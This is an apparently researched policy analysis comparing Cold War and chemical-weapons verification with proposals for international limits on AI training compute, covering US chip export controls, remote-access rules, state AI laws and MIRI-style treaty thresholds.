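Long-range rockets show that a technology can move between categories. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites at the time, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviets refused and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos while space rockets still took off from well-known open pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

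By contrast, as satellites took on more tasks, it became harder to tell a repair craft from a weapon, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that Cold War politics also affected both outcomes, and they claim only that technology made agreement easier or harder, other things being equal.

Vaynman and Volpe's theory leaves out how destructive a weapon is, which is half of the chemical rule. The chemical negotiators relaxed checks on bulk goods partly to spare industry the burden, whereas the theory treats a large market as a reason governments will resist inspections, even if they would like more of them. Chemical weapons fit the theory awkwardly, because they had few military uses while the chemical industry was widespread, and companies pressed for limits on inspection to protect their trade secrets.

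Civilian reactors and their fuel plants are hard to distinguish from a weapons programme because the same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But they have little use besides generating electricity, and they are separate from other industry. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but did not expect the inspectors to learn about the country's other forces. States accepted inspections of their nuclear plants under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

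Fermenters can brew beer or grow vaccines or disease agents, and they are used in food, drug and chemical production everywhere. The Biological Weapons Convention, which covers them, has no inspection system. According to War on the Rocks, disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls also contributed to the failure of negotiations to create one.

Data centres share features with both reactors and fermenters. Like a reactor, a large cluster is conspicuous and depends on a few suppliers. Its owner can also change what it produces without changing the equipment, as with a fermenter. The same cluster might serve shoppers, researchers and an intelligence agency in one week. An inspector who measured its network traffic to check a training limit could also learn how a developer organises its work or how much computing power a country could mobilise in a crisis. War on the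 Rocks therefore places compute between missile silos and fermenters.

Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic. They expect AI to be used everywhere, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, and they advise governments to regulate harmful behaviour instead of limiting what states possess. This is a forecast, not a historical finding. Their data leave out technologies that can only be components of a weapon, such as microprocessors, and their argument about AI concerns the algorithms in military systems. A treaty on training runs would have to separate large runs from small ones instead of military from civilian use, and size is easier to judge from outside.

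Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful about this narrower task in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computation today, but that about five years of serious effort could make it possible. They reach this view even while assuming that developers can train models across many small sites and that armies and spies use the same hardware. Their scheme requires purpose-built checking devices in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides trust, where computers could examine confidential records and reveal only whether the operator had complied.

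If that works, inspections would expose little even if compute stayed widely used and hard to distinguish. According to War on the Rocks, separating the compliance result from other secrets is unproven against a hostile state. AI may also make this separation harder, since better analysis could extract secrets from records that once seemed harmless.

The theory applies better to individual sites than to compute as a whole. A campus that one developer rents for training has few other customers whose secrets an inspector might see, while a cloud company's general-purpose site may have thousands. States could make the two kinds easier to tell apart by agreeing to keep large training runs in declared places, much as silos separated missiles from space rockets. But the superpowers moved their missiles into silos for reasons other than arms control, and cloud companies would lose some of the flexibility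 that makes shared hardware profitable.

### The phosgene reply

A defender of the chemical model could answer that its negotiators faced the same conflict and resolved it. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, like the B300, are both dangerous and heavily traded, and the Convention still covers them. Its rules depend on each site's yearly tonnage as well as on which list a chemical is on, so they can exempt small producers of a dangerous bulk chemical without anyone having to decide that the chemical is harmless.

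This reply is largely right, and it weakens the case against borrowing from the Convention. The installation column in the table above uses the same method, with H100-equivalents in place of tonnes. Danger and commercial use need not be inversely related for every item, as long as the quantity that makes an item dangerous is far larger than most lawful users need. Gamers, small firms and most universities need far less hardware than 10²⁵ FLOP requires.

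The condition fails for the biggest commercial operators, which lawfully need as much compute as a cheat would. A site threshold would therefore exempt most organisations but not most of the hardware, 71% of which belongs to five companies. Some of their sites may be small, but a treaty would still have to deal closely with all five companies.

Phosgene also shows that a quantity threshold achieves little by itself. A plant big enough for routine inspection still has only about a 2.7% chance of a visit each year. That may be tolerable for phosgene, since a state using it as a weapon would also have to fill munitions and move them to troops, and other governments might notice. A forbidden training run needs no such further steps and can start and finish inside one building, on chips that were serving customers the day before. An AI treaty would therefore need to check large sites much more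 closely than large phosgene plants are checked, so exceeding its quantity threshold would have to trigger strict control, not just light control.

Counting by site also assumes that a site's owner controls what happens there. A chemical company usually knows what its plant is making, but a cloud company may not know what a customer is computing. OpenAI rents capacity from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has more recently signed with Google and Amazon, so no single owner's declaration would show its total capacity. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which moved about 300,000 H100-equivalents from one frontier developer to another. A declaration that named only the owner would not have shown this change.

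## How have existing laws spared ordinary commerce?

Governments have already had to decide which AI hardware and which AI companies to leave alone. The United States has controlled exports of AI chips since October 2022 to keep computing power from a few countries, above all China. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require companies training the largest models to manage the risks of those models. None of these is a treaty, but all include some way of letting ordinary business through. Companies have had up to four years to look for ways around the export rules.

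### What a chip is sold for

BIS said it wanted its 2022 controls to avoid undue interference with commercial trade. One of its methods is to set different thresholds for different markets, so a gaming chip can escape controls that cover an equally powerful data-centre chip. Since October 2023, chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres have been exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Data-centre chips can be controlled from a TPP of 1,600, depending on their performance density.

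There is a technical case for treating gaming cards more leniently. They have less memory than data-centre chips and lack their fast links, so an operator would struggle to use thousands of them in one training run. But a buyer can still put gaming cards in a server, and the maker can adjust a card to fit the rule. Nvidia's RTX 4090 scores about 5,300, so the 2023 rule covered it. By the end of that year Nvidia had announced a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, which scored about 4,700.

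Nvidia had already done this with data-centre chips, by slowing their links to below the threshold in the 2022 rule. Within weeks of that rule, it was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with the link speed cut from 600 to 400 GB per second. The H800 followed in 2023, with the H100's link speed cut from 900 to 400 GB per second. Both chips kept all of the speed that TPP measures.

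In October 2023, BIS replaced the link test with performance density and created what Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls a "gray zone" of chips that stay under the main limits but defeat the purpose of the rule. Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping these chips.

Nvidia then designed the H20. The new rule's two lower limits covered data-centre chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,368 on a chip of 814 mm², which gives a density of 2.9. It would have crossed the first limit if it had been 1.4% faster. Nvidia had cut the arithmetic speed used to calculate TPP but kept the memory fast, which the rule did not restrict.

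In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or link speed. Officials began granting licences that August, but Chinese regulators told local companies to stop ordering Nvidia's AI chips. Asia Financial's *Nvidia’s Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI* relays a Financial Times report that Chinese companies had steadily moved more of their training to data centres abroad after the April restriction, renting stronger chips instead of buying weaker ones.

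The performance density limit blocked one kind of redesign, much as the family entries in the chemical lists do, but it did not cover the H20. The letter worked more like the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion, because officials judged a particular product by what a buyer could do with it.

BIS has also stopped taking some designers' descriptions of their chips on trust. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), factories must presume that certain advanced logic chips are for data centres unless the designer has approved or authorised status or the factory can rebut the presumption in another permitted way. A July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) criticised one of these ways as a loophole that might be letting high-end chips reach China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrowed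 it.

That change soon affected ordinary goods. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites a Financial Times report that the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung had begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most of the phone chips eventually, but notes that the agency processes licences slowly. A rule that presumes a chip is dangerous is harder to get around than one based on how the chip is marketed, but it makes phone makers wait until the presumption is rebutted.

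### How much a buyer gets

BIS has also tried to exempt small orders. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have required a licence to send advanced chips to almost any country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an exception for low volumes, which allowed each final recipient 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year in any number of shipments. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit was equal to 1,700 H100s. Because BIS set the limit in TPP, a buyer of faster chips would have been allowed fewer of them.

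This allowance would be generous for a treaty. A cluster of 1,700 H100s running at a third of its rated speed would need about seven months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. A buyer who used the whole allowance three years in a row would have 5,100 H100s, enough to finish the same run in ten weeks. Officials would also have had to notice when several recipients had the same owner.

The exception was never really tested, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested against it. In March 2026, press reports described a draft with bands at 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips and heavier conditions for larger orders. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the original one.

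Another quantity limit depends on lawful trade. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse sales to China of the H200 (a version of the H100 with more and faster memory) and chips of similar performance, and began reviewing them case by case. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may total no more than half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. A testing laboratory must check every shipment, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users.

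This formula gives commercially successful chips a larger allowance, much as the Convention is more lenient towards widely traded chemicals. If American customers took a million H200s, Chinese customers could receive up to 500,000. That many chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 17 hours, even at a third of their rated speed. The allowance for the country BIS wants to restrain would therefore grow with American demand, and only the case-by-case review would limit the total. In November, Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs* reported that Nvidia was no longer shipping H200s to China, although the government had allowed some sales.

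### Who uses the computing power

Limits on chip sales did little to restrict renting. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes a May 2026 notice in which BIS confirmed that its licence requirements for advanced chips also covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. But a Chinese company could still rent time on chips that somebody else owned in Malaysia. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026, and a third of the compute it could use to train the most advanced models.

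The November 2026 rule is a response to this. Anyone who sends advanced US-controlled chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if they know that the site gives, or will give, companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of all the chips' TPP scores. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, 223 B300s or four of Nvidia's 72-chip B300 racks would exceed the limit.

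This threshold is less than half of the old low-volume allowance. It limits how much computing power a site may provide to a particular group of customers, regardless of when the chips arrived, whereas the allowance limited how much a buyer could receive in a year. Customers renting just under the limit would need about 15 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, but less than seven weeks to perform 10²⁴, the lowest ceiling among current treaty proposals.

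Officials also use an older test based on a customer's share of the site. BIS says that since 2023 exporters have needed a licence if a Chinese company is the exclusive or primary user of a data centre, meaning it uses more than 50% of the computing power. Under that test, a Chinese company renting 49,000 of the 100,000 H100s at one site would not trigger the licence requirement, but one renting 600 of 1,000 would. The new threshold reverses both results. Shortly before the rule came out, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, Nvidia had told data-centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. An operator could meet that condition and still be far above 12 million TPP.

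The rule also covers several ways of staying below the threshold:

- **Splitting sites:** BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which are separate buildings that share resources and workloads as a single whole. A digital connection counts as a link.
- **Using another company:** the rule covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and also customers from other countries who train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one.
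- **Changing the use later:** a data centre that starts serving covered customers above the threshold needs authorisation, even if it had no part in importing the chips.
- **Refusing to answer:** if a data centre cannot or will not say who its customers are, the chip seller must presume a violation unless it can resolve the doubt.

National Law Review points out that the text does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this, but for now a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. A customer might also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, keeping each provider below the threshold, although BIS might treat the sites as linked if the customer used them together. Baker and colleagues' approach of counting all the chips under one controller would close this gap, but it would require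 information that no single provider has.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has any authority to control computing services. BIS had supported a bill to grant that authority, but Congress has not passed it.

### An exception for recommender systems

The November rule exempts one use by name, the "commercial recommender system". A data centre can provide any amount of computing power for such a system without the supplier needing a licence under the new threshold. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the definition, which requires the system to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. It may use people's behaviour, their past transactions or the features of the items. A system that generates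 text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify.

The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP the customer gets and what checks the supplier made, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Katten also found that the regulation exempts these systems, but the document's introduction seems to let existing operators continue serving them for only 90 days before they need a licence.

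In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the United States wants other countries to adopt its technology for "legitimate commercial purposes". Recommenders fit that description well, since online shops and social media companies depend on them. The announcement does not mention recommenders, so this explanation for the exception is an inference.

The exception resembles the activity rule in the earlier comparison of five operators and shares its weakness. An operator could report honestly in January, train a forbidden model in June and return to product recommendations in July. The change of use would break the rule, but the chips and the building would look the same throughout.

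The customers most likely to use the exception also develop AI models. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor that probably have Chinese tenants, gets 69% of its revenue from one company that has a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance needs enormous recommenders and also trains general-purpose models. Chris McGuire, a commentator quoted by ChinaTalk, said that a broad reading could make the exception "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

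A narrower exception could cap the amount of exempt computing power or require an operator to keep recommenders on a separate cluster without the fast network that training needs. The second condition would be easier to verify than "exclusively used", but it would be expensive for companies that move chips between jobs. Some recommenders are also large enough to need a fast network for their own training.

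### Rules that only require a report

Some rules allow trade as long as someone reports it. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their power use and their imports of graphics processors, the type of chip that includes Nvidia's accelerators. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported the plan shortly before the new US rule took effect.

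Officials could check the two figures against each other. A thousand B300s draw about 1.1 MW before cooling and other equipment. If a data centre reported importing 1,000 of them and drew 10 MW, officials would have reason to ask what else was running, though ordinary servers might account for the difference.

The United States is also adding reporting requirements. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports every month. The reports include the parties and their ultimate parent companies, the destination, the end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date (National Law Review, 2026).

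If Malaysia carries out its plan, two governments will hold records of the same shipments and could compare them, as the OPCW does for chemicals. Most of the chemical records do not match, but chips should be easier to compare than tonnes of a liquid mixture because they come in whole units with model numbers. Neither government has announced an exchange of records.

A reporting rule is attractive mainly because it puts little burden on lawful buyers. It is also hard to evade through chip design, because it sets no limit to stay under. A cheat has to omit chips from the report or lie about them, and officials will discover this only if they have a second source or visit the site.

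### The size of the developer

The laws on AI developers set their thresholds by training run instead of by chip. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by moving work out of pre-training. All of these developers must publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

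New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, originally applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test.

The choice between a spending test and a revenue test matters because some developers spend heavily but earn little. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. If it trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the original New York test would probably cover it, but a revenue test would not. A government laboratory might have no revenue. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford compliance staff, but it would be a poor trigger for a treaty whose members worry about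 each other's state programmes.

A revenue test gives larger businesses more duties, whereas the Convention puts heavily traded chemicals on a more lenient list. The contrast is only partial, because a plant that makes more of a listed chemical is also more likely to have to report it and admit inspectors. But tonnage measures how much of the dangerous substance a plant makes, while revenue may have nothing to do with AI, since a company can earn $500 million from advertising without training any model. California and New York therefore apply the revenue test only after the developer has crossed the FLOP limit.

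The EU's AI Act also treats commercial success as a reason for more scrutiny. A developer can argue that its model is an exception to the Act's 10²⁵ FLOP presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below that figure based on criteria that include its abilities and number of users. The Act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the market. This makes sense for a regulator worried about harm to the public, because a faulty model with many users can hurt more people. The test would be less useful in a treaty against secret training, since an unreleased model has no customers.

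China proposed a similar mixture of tests in October 2026. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would require a licence to export a frontier model that has at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, or ranks in the top ten on a leaderboard for measures such as intelligence or usage. Any one of these would be enough, so a model trained with less compute could still need a licence because of its size or popularity.

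### Which tests were hardest to get round

The chip limits have the longest record, and companies repeatedly found legal ways around them. How much performance they had to give up depended on how the rule combined its tests. The 2022 rule covered only chips that were both fast and well connected, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the links between chips without reducing arithmetic speed. The 2023 rule covered data-centre chips that reached either of two lower limits. Nvidia could still design around it, but had to make the H20's arithmetic 85% slower than the H100's.

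The 12-million threshold looks like the strongest test on paper because it adds up computing power across linked buildings and related companies, so companies cannot avoid it by redesigning a chip or opening a subsidiary. It immediately affected companies' plans. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay training of the company's next models, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Alibaba warned that it might have to change some of its overseas data centre plans.

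Those reactions came within days of the rule's release, and enforcement has barely begun. ChinaTalk expects some capacity to keep reaching Chinese companies through intermediaries that look harmless. It gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and is now under US criminal investigation. Whether or not charges follow, hiding a customer is riskier than selling an H20. Nvidia could advertise the H20 openly because the chip complied with the rule, but a data centre that conceals its customers has to keep false records that a government can later uncover.

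## Where do proposed AI agreements draw the line?

National laws on AI developers apply to training runs starting at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Treaty proposals generally start lower. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and lists thresholds of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP in a year. At that rate, one chip would cross the lowest of those lines in about a month, and 800 chips would cross the highest in a year.

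A treaty needs a second number, the size above which a cluster must be monitored, so that inspectors know which buildings to watch. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, have proposed values for both numbers.

### A limit of 16 chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out MIRI's draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe AI much more capable than people at every mental task could wipe out humanity. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI.

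One proposed agreement would let developers train models with up to 10²² FLOP without telling anyone, require permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and ban larger runs. It would set a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments could not realistically stop people from using those models, but they could stop large modifications.

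Before starting a training run in the middle band, a developer would have to hand over its code, its training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Two on-site inspectors, one from the United States and one from China, would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods from an approved list. During training, the coalition's technical staff could ask for copies of the model and order a pause if its abilities worried them.

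The hardware limit is 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Any larger cluster would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until they were destroyed under supervision.

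Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely.

Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on a job together, or are in servers linked at more than 25 gigabits per second. A cluster is also over the limit if its memory exceeds 1,280 GB, the memory of 16 H100s. The memory limit closes the gap that Nvidia used when it designed the H20. With a speed limit alone, an owner could keep 106 H20s outside the monitored facilities. The memory limit allows only 13, because each H20 has 96 GB.

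The limit is already tight for newer hardware. Eight Nvidia B300s, which fit in one server, count as 18 to 28 H100s. A university with 500 H100s would come under the same continuous monitoring as a frontier developer, so the draft has no lightly checked tier for hardware. Inspectors could use different methods at different sites, depending on how likely each site is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security, but the size of the owner's lawful business would make no difference.

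Commercial use matters only through exemptions for particular activities. The draft mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that the head of the coalition's technical body considers safe. An exempt training run could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or be presumed approved in the middle band. A shopping platform training a product recommender would have to apply under "other work", and the popularity of its service would not count in its favor.

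*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same FLOP limits and 16-chip line, but it counts only speed, not memory. Sixteen chips is twice the number the book calls clearly safe. The main difference is in the middle band, where a developer may begin if the treaty's agency does not respond to its report within 30 days, although the agency can extend its review as often as it likes. Exemptions need a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council.

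A deadline matters to a business planning a product. Under MIRI's version, either superpower could block a rival's harmless medical model by withholding its signature for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Proposals that leave the number open

Scholefield and her co-authors propose a "conditional" treaty that does not specify a FLOP threshold. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in Britain, Japan and several other countries, would set the threshold and revise it. Developers below it would have no duties under the treaty. For those above it, the institutes would test each model during development, and accredited auditors would check security and management. Governments would have to pause a project if the institutes judged its risk unacceptable, but no training run would be illegal because of its size alone. Cloud companies would report how much computing power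 their customers use and verify who the customers are.

Some earlier drafts in the review combine permission and prohibition. Tolga Bilge's proposed treaty would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP, and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues would give an international laboratory no special treatment.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of legal rules, tracking systems and limits built into chips that would stop training runs above a ceiling. It proposes that a panel of experts set the ceiling. It mentions 10²⁵ FLOP for a run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster as examples from other proposals.

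Those two figures would work badly together in one treaty. A cluster rated at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s, could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in three days. An operator just under the cluster threshold could therefore break the training limit more than 100 times a year without appearing on the list of monitored sites.

Al Ramiah and her co-authors borrow openly from the Chemical Weapons Convention. They want a registry of chips, compulsory declarations of data centres, and a body like the OPCW that can inspect suspected sites at a member's request. But they describe the chemical schedules as a ranking by potential for misuse and leave out the second criterion, the size of lawful trade.

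The proposed agreements come closer to considering commercial use in their plans for chip production. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs according to estimated legitimate need, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest similar quotas for AI chips, which governments could adjust as demand changes. Under these quotas, lawful demand would help determine how many chips companies make, but not how closely inspectors watch each buyer.

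| Proposal | What it leaves free | What it asks of the middle | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | runs up to 10²² FLOP; clusters up to 16 H100-equivalents | written approval from US and Chinese inspectors | runs above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Book treaty | the same | a report in advance; 30 days' silence means approval | runs above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Conditional treaty | runs below a threshold that safety institutes choose | tests and audits above the threshold | continuing a project that the institutes judge too risky |
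| Compute Pause Button | runs below a ceiling that experts choose | registration, customer checks and licences for hardware | runs above the ceiling |

### What each line allows in a year

The next table shows what a cluster of each size could compute at 40% of its rated speed. At a third of rated speed, the times would be a fifth longer. A 750-chip cluster is close to 12 million TPP, the level at which the new US rule on remote access applies.

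| H100-equivalents | Source of the figure | FLOP in a year | Time for 10²⁴ | Time for 10²⁵ | Time for 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | MIRI's draft and the book treaty | 2 × 10²³ | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 750 | US remote-access rule | 9 × 10²⁴ | 39 days | 13 months | 11 years |
| 8,000 | for comparison | 10²⁶ | 4 days | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| 10,000 | second stage of a phased option in MIRI's draft | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | 3 days | 4 weeks | 10 months |
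| 100,000 | President Biden's 2023 order; first stage of MIRI's phased option | 1.25 × 10²⁷ | 7 hours | 3 days | 4 weeks |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years, rather than five, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. They assume that the operator trains with 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's speed, and achieves 50% of the rated speed. Someone carefully evading the agreement might manage both, so the five-year figure is somewhat optimistic.

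The hardware line depends on the training limit and on how long the parties want a cheat with one unwatched cluster to need:

largest unwatched cluster = forbidden FLOP ÷ (1.25 × 10²² × years a cheat should need)

If an unregulated cluster must need at least five years to reach the banned amount of training compute, a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP limits unregulated clusters to 16 chips. The limit rises to 160 chips for a ban at 10²⁵ FLOP and 1,600 for a ban at 10²⁶. The burden on universities and small firms therefore depends mostly on where governments set the training limit.

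The formula also assumes that a cheater has only one cluster. To perform 10²⁴ FLOP within a year, an operator needs 80 H100s, or five clusters of 16. At 2025 prices they would cost about $2.5 million, and they could sit in five ordinary offices. MIRI's draft forbids owners to pool clusters in this way, but nobody would routinely monitor clusters that small. Slow connections between the offices would hinder training, though perhaps less over time, since developers are learning to train with less communication.

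### How many sites each line would cover

Two sets of figures give rough limits. One is the 2023 estimate of data-centre numbers that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. In that estimate, the number of sites falls about fivefold for each tenfold increase in size between 0.1 and 10 MW. The first column of figures below assumes that this pattern also holds for smaller and larger sites, and that each H100-equivalent needs about one kilowatt.

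The number of chips sold also limits how many sites could reach the line. Customers had bought 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and dividing that total by the threshold, in H100-equivalents, gives the maximum number of sites.

| Line (H100-equivalents) | Data centres that large, for any purpose, 2023 | Sites that all the chips could fill | Best guess for AI sites |
|---|---|---|---|
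| 16 | 40,000–100,000 | 1.25 million | tens of thousands |
| 750 | 2,000–8,000 | 27,000 | one or two thousand |
| 10,000 | 335–1,325 | 2,000 | a few hundred |
| 100,000 | 60–280 | 200 | a few dozen |

Both limits are generous because most data centres in the 2023 estimate do no advanced AI work, and real sites above a line usually hold far more chips than the minimum. The guesses use Epoch AI's ownership figures, which put the holdings of smaller companies and unidentified owners at 3.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That would make 34,000 clusters if they averaged 100 H100-equivalents each, but only 3,400 if they averaged 1,000, so the guess for the lowest line could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

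Estimates of how many sites the higher lines would cover are a little firmer. If the five largest owners kept their 14 million H100-equivalents in sites averaging 40,000, they would have about 350 sites. The large facilities Epoch AI had identified held about 3 million in total, enough for at most 30 sites of 100,000. But the world's stock has been tripling each year, so a line that covered 30 sites at the end of 2025 may cover many more now.

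The OPCW has about 5,000 inspectable sites and makes 200 visits a year. A 16-chip line could give an AI inspectorate several times as many sites to cover, and MIRI's draft asks for continuous monitoring. Continuous monitoring is feasible only if owners bring their small clusters together, so the draft lets the coalition order a government to concentrate its chips if they are in too many places to watch.

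### Why draw the line low

Nobody knows how much training it would take to produce a dangerous system, so Scher and colleagues set their proposed limit below the level at which they expect danger. They accept that models already in use exceed it. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit.

Scher and colleagues also expect algorithms to keep improving. If they improve threefold a year, a line that starts at 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to 1.8 after two years and 0.2 after four, which is less than one fast gaming card. Governments would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong.

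Scher and colleagues propose restricting research as well as hardware. Their draft would stop work on better training methods for the most capable general models. The treaty draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would also restrict research into training across scattered machines or consumer hardware. Scher and colleagues concede that limiting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. But the 16-chip line depends on these limits, so a government that rejects them would have little reason to expect the line to last.

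### Why draw it high

A high threshold affects few companies, and most of the sites above it are already known. Scher and colleagues think that governments could locate the biggest data centres within days or weeks. Under their proposed agreement, monitoring would cover sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next 30, with smaller ones to follow. Their precedent is the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries found them hard to detect.

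Baker and colleagues take a middle position by limiting their analysis to thousands of high-end chips running for several months. At 40% of rated speed, 4,000 H100s would perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months. That scope suits a treaty that caps training at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP much better than one that caps it at 10²⁴, which the same cluster would exceed in about a week.

MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the phased start gives a government time to move chips out of large sites before the lower lines take effect. If the parties never got beyond the first phase, an operator with 90,000 H100s would never face checks and could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight hours. A line at 100,000 chips can help build confidence between governments, but it is too high to enforce any of the training limits that treaty drafters have suggested.

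### Who counts the cost to business

Scher and colleagues discuss commerce more than the other drafters do. They admit that their agreement would give up useful AI, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. But they argue that some of the burden is bearable. Companies could keep running existing models. Inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips at the factory, so inspections would cause little disruption to the rest of the semiconductor industry. They think moving a small cluster into a larger building would be tolerable because cloud customers already use remote machines. The US government would have to pay for any private property it took.

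MIRI puts no figure on any of these costs, and a figure would probably not change its conclusion. It argues that a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and no market could be big enough to justify a more lenient tier when the danger is that large. People who accept MIRI's estimate of the risk would use the chemical rule only to decide which harmless activities to exempt.

Scholefield and colleagues say little about what their audits would cost developers, and they exclude effects on jobs and inequality from their review. They discuss trade mainly as a reward for joining, since member countries could gain access to one another's markets. Al Ramiah and colleagues say that AI policy has to balance safety with innovation and growth, but they do not use that balance to choose a threshold. They treat the many civilian uses of chips mainly as a practical problem, because millions of chips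 are made each year and tracking them has to be automatic.

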